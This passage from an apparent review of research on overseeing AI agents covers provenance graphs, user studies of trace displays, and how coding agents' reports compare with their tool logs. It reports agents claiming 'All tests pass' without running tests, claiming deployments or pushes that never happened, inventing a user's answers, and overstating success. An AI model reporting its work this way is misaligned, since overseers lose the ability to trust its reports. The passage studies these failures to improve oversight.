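In the bus example, the script opens the passenger counts by filename, which gives an exact link. Only the word "January" connects the newspaper article to the script, and January is also a row in the passenger counts. At best, both sources become candidates, and the reader still doesn't know which one led the agent to its baseline.

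Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom whose electron has a spin of 3/2. The agent had to calculate the frequency of a transition between two closely spaced energy levels. The relevant calls are scattered among others in the log, but the graph shows that physical constants and several properties of the particles all feed into one intermediate number, *A*. That number is used to calculate two energy shifts, which determine the final frequency. A physicist with time for one check would do well to choose *A*, because an error there would affect every later result. This shows how dependency links can inform *L*. The researchers also compared the graph with the benchmark's list of expected tools and found that the agent had covered the required steps, though this does not guarantee that its numbers were right.

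AgentTrails can also merge the graphs of several runs of the same task. In a gene-analysis example, the best-scoring run went directly from the data to the result, while the next two best included extra steps. An overseer might use the merged graph to find unusual steps to check. However, the benchmark had scored those runs, and an overseer doing real work has no such scores. Comparing runs would also miss any mistake they all share, such as a January baseline that the agent chooses every time.

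The researchers marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten logs to check how accurate the rebuilt links are. They call the early results promising but give no figures.

### Who did the checking

All three systems can store an entry that amounts to "verified". In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, to see what a reader could learn from them about oversight. They found that 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, while 4 clearly described an independent checker. Another 36 mentioned tests, critics or reviewers without making clear whether these were independent. The exact counts are uncertain because a single researcher did the main coding, the sample was skewed towards detailed documents, and companies may have safeguards they don't publish. Even so, the gap between 37 and 4 is wide.

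Shi and DiFranzo want every use of "verified" to come with four details: who or what did the checking, what evidence the checker had, how separate the checker was from the agent, and what happens if the check fails. In the bus example, "verified" could mean that the agent reread its own table, that a second copy of the model looked at the table and agreed, or that a script recalculated the figures from the operator's file. It could also mean that a transport analyst reviewed the method, and of these checkers only the analyst is likely to object to the use of January.

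The script is quite independent of the model but still doesn't help. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) explains why by distinguishing the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool examines and the verdict the tool returns. The verdict may be reliable about the artefact even when the artefact differs from the claim. For example, someone translating a theorem for a proof-checking program might change "odd" to "prime", and the program will still accept the new statement as well formed. Agreement among several AI systems doesn't rule out this mismatch, since they can all misread the claim in the same way.

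They propose testing a check by changing one assumption or piece of data and running the check again. If it still passes when the change should have mattered, it never used that item. In the bus analysis, an overseer could swap January for another month. The recalculated figures would still match the operator's file, which would show that the script checked the arithmetic but not the comparison.

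Whether a reviewer is independent also depends on who counts as the originator of the work. The nuclear quality standard NQA-1 requires someone other than the originator to verify work. If an agent counts as the originator of its code, the person who prompted it could sign off as an independent reviewer. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* rules this out by treating whoever directs the agent as the author, however much of the code the agent wrote, so a second person has to verify it. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) mentions a scheme, F(AI)2R, that records human and AI contributions along with explicit verification states. A state such as "verified" would still need Shi and DiFranzo's four details beside it.

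### What a demonstration can establish

Together, these demonstrations are decent evidence that three things are possible, none of which was obvious in advance: software can capture an agent's prompts alongside ordinary computing steps, a reader can trace a claim to the test behind it, and at least some dependencies can be recovered from an old log.

These demonstrations are poor evidence that overseers will find more errors with a provenance graph. The people who built each system also chose the example and knew what was in it. PROV-AGENT's fault was assumed, LEDGER's sessions ended well, and AgentTrails' physics run covered the expected steps. No reviewer in the three demonstrations found an error with the graph that they would have missed with the plain log, and the researchers didn't time anyone. A proper comparison would give two groups the same runs with known errors and the same amount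 of time, but give one group the graph and the other the ordinary log. The group with the graph might do worse if its neat paths reassure people too early.

### The survey's three gaps

The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests that these shortcomings are common. The first gap it identifies is that few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses. Systems that compare claims with sources mostly cover retrieved documents and leave out the agent's tool calls, while systems that control tool calls often don't check whether claims have support. The survey's table lists only each system's main purpose, so it can show that such combinations are limited but not that none exist.

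The published descriptions of the observability and provenance systems in the survey, including PROV-AGENT, do not report signatures or other ways to detect tampering. Without such protection, whoever operates the agent could edit the log or remove parts of it unnoticed. This matters little to a developer debugging their own agent but a great deal to an outside auditor. Protection against tampering would not make the log correct, since a signed graph can still contain a mistaken `supports` edge.

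According to the survey, these two findings warrant some caution because the unreviewed preprints in its sample are concentrated in areas such as observability and the control of running agents, where it also reports the sharpest gaps.

The remaining gap is in benchmarks, which explains why neither LEDGER nor AgentTrails comes with an accuracy figure. None of the 25 entries in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs to final answers and repairs. Researchers need runs with correctly labelled links and runs they can replay, so adding more tasks of the usual kind wouldn't help. Wu and colleagues have made a small start on the labels by marking 234 links.

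Labelling is difficult for three reasons. Missing entries leave nothing to label, so researchers would need to run a second, exhaustive recorder alongside the one under test to measure completeness. Labelling each dependency link requires a separate rerun. Competent annotators can also draw different graphs of the same run, for example because they disagree about whether a passage that was available but unnecessary counts as a dependency. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any graph from an agreed set, scoring each link by how many annotators included it, or keeping only the links needed to explain the result. With any of these methods, researchers would have to report how often the annotators agreed, because that limits how high a system's score can meaningfully be.

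## Experiments with people checking agent traces

Only experiments with people can show whether a record of an agent's work raises *d*, the chance that a reviewer recognises an error, or lowers *c*, the time a check takes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three such studies by a team mostly from Microsoft Research. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience of agents. They used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent completes tasks in a web browser. Its trace shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and regular screenshots.

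### Errors people missed in a plain trace

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once, because people who use these agents want to do other things while they wait. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save over four visits by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, participants and the agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10 and the aquarium saving in 10 of 12.

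The most common fault in the aquarium task was a made-up youth price, which the agent estimated in six attempts because it could not find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them went on to get the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Like the January baseline in the bus example, both choices take up very little of a long trace, look harmless and change the answer.

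The one failed pizza order went wrong in a different way. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the agent logged that all three items had gone into the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. Comparing the agent's closing message with the trace would not have helped, because the trace was also false. Magentic-UI's trace mixes screenshots captured by software with the agent's own descriptions of its actions, so a reader who trusts all of it equally is trusting a good deal of self-report.

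The figure of 10 in 12 doesn't measure *d*, because it includes people who saw the estimated price and could not repair it. It also depends on what counts as wrong. The aquarium changes its prices daily, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the average, one the maximum and one weekends only. Another participant saw that the agent had returned five of the six tuna recipes and thought this was "probably good enough". Everyone had the same display, so the study can't show whether a different one would have helped.

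The study shows how people read a trace when left to themselves. Many looked at the final answer first, and several opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. Others had doubts but didn't act on them. One participant saw that the agent had left an aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried to shorten it. Designers of provenance displays had faced that problem well before AI agents. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention several early tools that summarise large provenance graphs, regroup them or let readers move between levels of detail. One of these, InProv, comes from a 2013 evaluation of displays for file-system provenance, which records how programs read and write files. For an agent's run, the designer must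 also decide whether to summarise what the agent did or the requirements a correct answer would have to meet.

The second study compared three answers to that question. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation display was a short justification of the agent's answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The Specification left out the process and listed requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and assumptions that affected the answer. For the bus analysis, the Flowchart would show the agent opening the counts, opening the article, running the comparison and making the table. The Specification might tick "compares ridership before and after the fare cut" and list "uses January as the month before" as an assumption.

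Each participant judged nine finished runs, three with each display. The agent's answer was wrong in six of the nine. Participants had access to the full trace throughout.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
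| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

*The counts follow from the published percentages.*

The Specification has no advantage over Citation for an overseer who is short of time, although it looks best when the extra time it takes is ignored. Counting time spent on both right and wrong answers, participants caught one error every 25 minutes with the Flowchart, every 19 with Citation and every 20 with the Specification. These times include thinking aloud and filling in the answer form, so they are useful only for comparing the displays.

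Even the ranking by accuracy is uncertain. Each display had its own three tasks, so the Flowchart's errors may have been harder to find, and only six judgements separate first from last. Participants could also answer "insufficient information", and the first author decided before the analysis for which tasks that was correct. It was correct for both tasks where Citation showed a wrong answer, but for only one of the two such tasks with each of the other displays. Citation's 52 percent may therefore overstate its accuracy.

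Participants' opinions differed from the other results. On average they preferred the Specification, narrowly ahead of Citation, and liked the plain Magentic-UI trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them validate an answer, the plain trace came first because it had the most detail. The study did not measure accuracy with the plain trace alone, so it cannot show whether they were right.

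### A reasonable process as a reason to trust

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another believed the result because the steps seemed logical. These participants relied too much on the agent because they took a plausible process as proof of a right answer.

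A plausible process is only good evidence of a right answer if agents that go wrong usually have implausible ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in three is wrong, and the process looks sensible in 95 percent of runs with right answers and 85 percent of runs with wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process then lowers the chance of an error only from 33 percent to 31 percent, which is too little to justify skipping further checks. Language models are good at producing sensible-looking plans, and an agent that opens the right page but misreads the price would have the same flowchart as one that reads it correctly.

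Suh and colleagues heard of similar cases when they interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers before building their own display. One interviewee had confirmed that an agent followed the intended plan but later discovered an implementation error that affected the result. Another found by accident that an agent had fixed a sample size at 20 instead of 2,000. A summary of the steps would probably have looked fine in both cases.

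The presence of evidence could reassure people in the same way. One participant in the second study accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every criterion they could think of. Some participants believed they had checked thoroughly even though they had not opened all the screenshots.

Participants also used the process to catch errors, which is a reason for displays to show it. One task asked for Yellowstone hikes that people with children had recommended, and a participant realised from the Flowchart that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. People felt lost without the process, and one said of the Specification that "context is very torn apart". Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the Specification, compared with four times for the Flowchart and twice for Citation. Another participant explained that an early error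 makes everything after it unreliable, and that Citation made this hard to see when it presented the steps out of order.

These accounts are consistent if seeing the agent's process helps people notice missing steps but does little to help them notice steps the agent took and got wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, an overseer should look for missing steps in the graph and check the underlying records before trusting the steps it shows.

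### Faster checking, but no more errors found

For the third study, the researchers combined the parts that had worked. Their new interface kept the full trace and added the lists of requirements and assumptions, with each item linked to the passage or screenshot it came from. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants, who had about five minutes to judge each answer and could use the web freely.

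| | Plain trace | Combined interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the data, so readers can compare effects measured in seconds with effects measured on a seven-point scale. The formula is *g* = *J*(*M*₂ − *M*₁)/*s*, where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the standard deviation and *J*, slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. For the time taken, *g* is 0.968 × (229.6 − 270.8)/61.7, or about −0.65. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

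The intervals matter more than the labels. For accuracy, the data are compatible with anything from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. The interval for time includes zero, so the speed-up might be due to chance. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The calculations for time and confidence appear to treat each judgement as coming from a different person, but the same 12 people made several each, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The researchers acknowledge that the study has low statistical power.

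The four-point gain in accuracy amounts to 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the plain trace and the same number with the new interface, so the gain came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected when using the plain trace. Participants found errors somewhat faster with the new interface. Averaged over all the answers, including the right ones, it saved about 12 seconds, or 5 percent.

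The change in confidence may be the more serious finding for targeted review. With the plain trace, participants' average confidence was 5.05 when they rightly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they wrongly accepted one, so an overseer could look for mistakes by rechecking the answers they felt unsure about. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so feeling unsure no longer pointed to the mistakes. Each average rests on between 11 and 24 judgements, and a larger study might not find the same thing. If it did, the interface would be removing one of the easiest ways for an overseer to tell where the errors are.

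### Ticks that repeated the agent's mistakes

The new interface was partly simulated. The researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, a method called Wizard of Oz, in which a person does the work that software would do in a finished product. They followed the trace even where it was wrong, so participants saw a green tick whenever the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement.

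That choice makes the test harsh but realistic, since software such as LEDGER's tracer could copy the agent's false statements too. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence, and one participant complained that a tick looked completely certain. The test was generous in another respect, because a person who reads a run closely may notice unstated assumptions better than current software does. An automatic version would also make its own mistakes, and the researchers say it would need a separate evaluation.

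Participants tended to check whatever was easiest to verify, such as sums or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere in the process. An overseer who did this with the bus report would recalculate the 8 percent, get the same figure and stop checking.

Participants had free access to the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life. A good display could help people who rely on it alone more than it helped these participants, and a misleading one could do them more harm.

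The combined design may have made participants less likely to accept a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable, a mistake the Flowchart encouraged. They gave this reason less often than in the second study. However, they may have shifted some of their trust to the lists. One participant decided to accept results because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

### When the tests pass

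A larger experiment shows how people respond to an accurate but incomplete check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write each function. Participants could read and run the code, question the agent and run a set of tests. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

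Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent), all of which came with passing tests. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily identified the faulty code when the tests failed. The study had no provenance display, but its silent defects closely resemble defects in code that has a `checked_by` link in LEDGER. The link would be true, since a named test did examine the function and the function passed, but participants still missed most of these defects. The experiment cannot show how many people would have missed them without the passing tests.

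Resolution rates ran from 8 percent for one defect to 75 percent for another, a much wider gap than the one between displays in the Magentic-UI study. Rates also rose with skill, from 17 percent for beginners to 39 percent for intermediate programmers and 57 percent for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. An overseer estimating *d* for the simple model should probably consider the kind of error and who is looking for it before considering the display.

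Confidence was a poor guide to which defects people had missed, and feedback did little to improve it. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The rate of resolved silent defects then rose from 28 to 51 percent, while average confidence on those tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were a better guide, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for defects they missed. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other usually reported checking more thoroughly on the one they caught. Overseers may therefore find it more useful to ask themselves how much they checked than how sure they are.

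Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they resolved the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8 on the others. Fixing a defect takes time once it's found, so this difference doesn't prove that participants would have resolved the remaining defects with five more minutes.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is tiny and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the result holds up, overseers are most likely to miss a defect during the good runs between failures.

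### A graph that did help people answer questions

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) report a much bigger benefit. Their system, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's run as a graph, with larger nodes for steps that took longer and red for failed actions. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about part of a real run. They used VibeTrace for five questions and the ordinary log of OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace runs on, for the other five. They answered 95 percent correctly in an average of 44.0 seconds with the graph, compared with 76 percent in 99.7 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

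These results measure performance and are the best evidence in these studies that a graph can reduce *c*. They are weaker evidence that a graph helps people find errors they don't already suspect. The headline figures combine questions about locating an error, identifying its cause, and understanding what the agent had done. The questions were also multiple-choice, so participants could see what to look for and had the right answer among their options, whereas participants in the Magentic-UI studies had to decide whether there was anything to find.

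That difference could explain why a diagram of steps did so well here when the Flowchart did worst of the three displays in the earlier study. A diagram of the process is a natural place to look for where a run failed, but checking whether the final answer is right often depends on details that a diagram leaves out.

The errors were probably of different kinds too. In one example case, an agent failed to produce the web page a user had asked for. The user opened three red nodes and found that a search tool had reached its usage limit, a command was too long and a tool call was invalid. The first had done no harm, and the other two happened because the agent had no permission to write files. Software can colour such failures red because a tool returned an error message. The script that compared April with January in the bus example ran without an error, so a graph like this would show it as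 an ordinary step.

Yan and colleagues also asked eight expert users to try the whole system. They rated it an average of 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and six of them spent most of their time in the trace panel. These results show that people found the graph pleasant and worth looking at, but don't measure errors.

### What ratings leave open

Nearly all the results for Atlas, the display that Suh and colleagues built after their interviews, are opinions. Atlas is for researchers returning to a long run they did not watch. It draws the run as a tree with the research goal at the root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and the recorded reasons. Users can arrange the run's papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph, and can trace a finding back to the decision that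 led to it.

Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on their own questions, one in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer. Runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items to review. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. For making sense of the run's output, the median ratings were 6.0 and 4.0. Median workload on a 20-point scale was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard workspace.

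Both workspaces contained the same information, including the directions that the agent had ruled out or postponed. Participants had trouble finding these in the chat transcript but saw them at once in the tree, and several picked one as a possible next experiment. This is promising for oversight, since people in the Magentic-UI studies complained of not knowing which options the agent hadn't taken. For example, if the tree showed an unused comparison with April of the previous year beside the January baseline, a reviewer might ask why the agent chose January. But the tree could show that comparison only if the agent had considered it.

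Suh and colleagues state that their measures do not establish better verification accuracy. The runs contained no planted errors, so the study could not count how many errors participants caught. The largest effect was on participants' confidence in identifying what to do next, and the third Magentic-UI study gives reason not to treat confidence as a stand-in for accuracy. Some participants found the two workspaces equally useful for judging whether findings addressed the research goal or contradicted each other. Each condition lasted only about 20 minutes, so people were still learning the interface.

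In a follow-up, six participants used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One of them had understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Provenance displays are meant to help users correct such misreadings, but one case doesn't show how often this happens or what the other participants missed. Two others looked in the tree for the reasoning behind a decision and found only a record of what the agent had done.

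### Intervening before or during the run

All the displays described so far help someone inspect work after it has gone wrong, but people can also intervene earlier. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) described setting controls in advance, planning with the agent and monitoring it live, as well as reviewing its work afterwards.

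Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person stayed involved. The researchers measured how often the agent took problematic actions and how often people successfully intervened once such an action was visible. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong gain in successful interventions. Participants did not rate any one strategy best overall, and their ratings differed most clearly on trust.

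In terms of the simple model, planning with the agent seems to lower *p*, the probability of an error, more dependably than any of these strategies raises *d*. This favours spending some of the overseer's time before the run starts. The interviews and comments from participants suggest why *d* is hard to raise. Even with a button to stop the agent, whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

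The first Magentic-UI study showed that planning also has a limit. Many consequential choices arise only when the agent meets an obstacle, such as a price it cannot find, so neither the person nor the agent can list them beforehand. The transport office, for example, could approve a plan to compare ridership before and after the fare cut even if the plan named no month. Asking about each choice as it arises would interrupt people constantly.

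## What logs of real coding sessions show about agents' own reports

Most developers who hand work to a coding agent have none of these displays and rely on the agent's self-report to decide what to check. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the work such reports cover, using 5,851 real sessions with 355,942 tool calls.

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that also supplied the material for FeedbackTrace, a benchmark for software that picks out steps for review. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues explain in *SWE-chat* (2026) that developers opt in by installing a tool from the company Entire.io. The tool logs each session and links it to the code the developer finally saved, marking which lines the agent wrote. The collection now holds almost 18,000 sessions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the first release,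 which covers 205 code repositories and leans towards early adopters with public projects. About 83 percent of the sessions in that release used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A session can leave three records: the plan the agent stated, the harness's log of its tool calls, and its self-report.

### Four measures

To compare prose with tool calls, the researchers sorted the steps in all three records into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated four scores.

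Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. If the log *L* has |*L*| actions and the report's claims match |*M*| of them, omission is 1 − |*M*|/|*L*|. Each claim can match at most one action.

Recoverability is how well a reader could rebuild the log from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action the report implied. If the model listed *g* actions, the log had *n*, and *m* matched in type, the score was F1 = 2*m*/(*g* + *n*), which is 1 for a perfect list.

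Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan *P*, and equals 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*)/|*P*|. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the largest number of steps that occur in both *P* and *L* in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Repair is positive when the report *R* resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. It equals LCS(*R*, *P*)/|*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*)/|*R*|.

Suppose the agent in the bus example planned to read the counts, write a script, run it, run a check of the totals and write a table. The log shows that it read the counts, read the article, wrote the script, ran it, wrote the table and reread the table. It then reported that it had run the comparison, checked the totals and made the table. Two of the three claims match actions in the log, which has six actions, so omission is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Four of the five planned steps appear in the log in order,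 so divergence is 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. All three claims match the plan but only two match the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

Now suppose the script crashed the first time, and the agent corrected it and ran it again. This adds two actions to the log.

| Measure | Bus run | Bus run with a crash | SWE-chat mean | SWE-chat median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.906 | 0.949 |
| Recoverability | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
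| Divergence | 0.20 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.333 |
| Repair | 0.33 | 0 | 0.105 | 0 |

*The bus figures are illustrative. The SWE-chat figures cover between 2,327 and 5,289 sessions, depending on which records a measure needs.*

The agent never checked the totals in either run, yet divergence and repair both fall to zero after the crash. These measures compare only types of action, so the second run of the script is matched with the missing check because both count as executing a command. The measures can easily miss a skipped check, which is what an overseer would most want to know about.

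### Four claims for 59 actions

On average, a report referred to 9.4 percent of the agent's actions, mostly because reports make few claims relative to the number of actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report and session of those sizes must have an omission (the share of actions left unmatched) of at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. If one of the four claims matches nothing, omission is 0.949, the same as the median in the real sessions. A report that covered half the actions would need about 30 claims, and few people would read it. The one-match rule also understates how much reports cover, because a sentence about editing twelve files counts as a reference to one edit.

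For targeted review, which actions a report omits matters more than how many. A count of omissions gives opening a file the same weight as running a command that deletes a folder, and 1,148 of the actions in the corpus looked irreversible in that way. In the bus run, the only omitted action that matters is reading the article.

The recoverability score has the same limit. It suggests that a reader with only the report could recover about a fifth of the log, but the reader tested was a language model, and a list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59. The score also covers only the types of actions, so a reader could infer that the agent wrote three files without knowing which three.

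Neither score is much help in identifying sessions that went wrong. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is statistically clear but far too small to guide an overseer. Recoverability was unrelated to how far the agent departed from its plan. Sparse reports are normal, so an overseer can't treat one as a warning.

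### Reports that drift towards the plan

When agents followed their plans exactly, their reports tended to resemble the log more than the plan. The further agents diverged from their plans, the closer their reports moved to the plan, and in the most divergent sessions the reports resembled the abandoned plan more than the work. The Spearman rank correlation between divergence and repair was 0.55, on a scale from −1 to 1.

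Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether long plans or short reports could explain this, and 95 percent of the effect remained after they controlled for the lengths of all three records. Classification errors remain a possible explanation, because the researchers classified plans and reports by their wording but tool calls by tool name and command. For example, if an agent edits a file through a shell command and the software labels the edit "execute", the plan and the report both contain a "write" that the log lacks. The session then scores high on divergence and repair even though the agent did what it had said it would.

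The researchers don't infer any intent to mislead, and a report that follows the old plan's order can still be accurate about the result. But an overseer who knows that the agent changed its plan should take the sequence of events from the log.

### Departure from the plan as a warning sign

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used 2,646 sessions to test whether an agent's divergence from its plan predicted that the developer would later modify or remove lines the agent had written. The odds ratio was 1.00 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 1.35), meaning that the estimated odds of a later correction were the same whether or not the agent had kept to its plan. An overseer who reviewed the fifth of sessions with the most divergence would have found about as many corrected ones as an overseer who picked the same number at random.

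On average, agents left out 28 percent of their planned steps. Agents often plan before they have read the code, so a change of plan may mean that the agent learned something.

But later correction is a weak measure of error. Baumann and colleagues found that developers in the newer release of SWE-chat deleted roughly 30 percent of the code agents had produced, and people delete working code for many reasons. If a developer missed a fault, the session would count as uncorrected. The worst sessions may also be missing from the data, because the logging tool saves nothing when a developer abandons the agent's output entirely. If leaving the plan did the most harm in those sessions, the study could not detect it.

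"The plan" is loosely defined here, because some agents wrote both a formal task list and a plan in prose. The two agreed poorly, with an average F1 of 0.275, and the researchers pooled them.

I would not use this score to choose which sessions to review. The null result doesn't settle whether a particular skipped step, such as a planned test that never ran, is worth flagging.

### "All tests pass"

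The researchers also compared 99 claims with the logs by hand. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass" without running any tests. It had only read files and searched the test files for text. Another agent reported sending its changes to the project's shared copy, but its log contains three edits and some commands that display changes, and none that sends them. A third claimed to have opened a numbered request to merge its code, but it had only inspected an automated test run and read configuration files. Other agents gave totals, such as 39 modified files or 62 new tests, that the researchers could not confirm from the logs.

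Most of the unsupported claims found in the corpus were about outcomes, and outcome claims made up 32 percent of all 20,641 claims. An outcome claim with no checking action behind it is a natural one to flag for review. Software can look for a test command without deciding whether the claim is true, much as an overseer using LEDGER can look for a missing `checked_by` edge. The overseer can often follow up easily by running the tests. Errors can have serious consequences, since people merge and release code based on these claims.

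Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark these claims, but they did not test this. They judged whether the log supported each claim, not whether it was true. When an agent said that tests had passed without running them, the tests might well have passed if someone had run them. A proper trial would run the missing checks, compare the error rates of marked and unmarked claims, and measure the time spent on each.

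The flag would also fire at very different rates for different products. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared closing messages with command logs in 18 short runs for each of 14 combinations of model and harness. Parikh counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. There were five such runs for Google's Gemini CLI, two for Claude Code, and none for most combinations. With so few runs, the ranking could easily change.

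### False claims with a real check behind them

Agents can make wrong claims even after running checks. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 339 claims from SWE-chat that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69 percent of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after real edits and passing tests. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its work to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version.

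A flag for missing checks would have caught neither of these, nor a case that *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce Docent Team, 2026) describes. An agent had to interview a user and record the answers, but its question tool was broken and returned blank answers to all sixteen questions. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. A program that looked only for a matching action would find the sixteen questions in the log, so an overseer would have to read the results to see that the answers were blank.

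Tests that agents write themselves are weak evidence even when they cover the right code. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, 73.8 percent of stages ended with the agent's own test passing. Of those stages, 52.7 percent passed hidden tests of the new feature, compared with 50.4 percent of all stages. In the simple model, a passing self-written test lowered the probability of failure only from about 50 percent to 47 percent, so an overseer who skipped every step with this kind of check link would miss many faults.

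Agents' admissions of failure seem to deserve more trust than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which covers agents that build or improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. In four of the nine contradictory reports, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form, sometimes because the agent had changed it after the last run. Software could detect such code by comparing the times of the last edit and the last test, which may be a better flag than the absence of a test.

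### A judge that was too lenient

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hoped to measure unsupported claims across the whole corpus. Fixed rules matched about 45 percent of claims to the log, and a small Claude model judged nearly all the rest. The model failed as a judge when tested against 99 hand-coded claims.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coder: supported | 29 | 7 |
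| Hand coder: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 claims, or 56 percent. Given how often each chose "supported", they would have agreed on about 45 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved. It was (0.556 − 0.455)/(1 − 0.455), or 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement.

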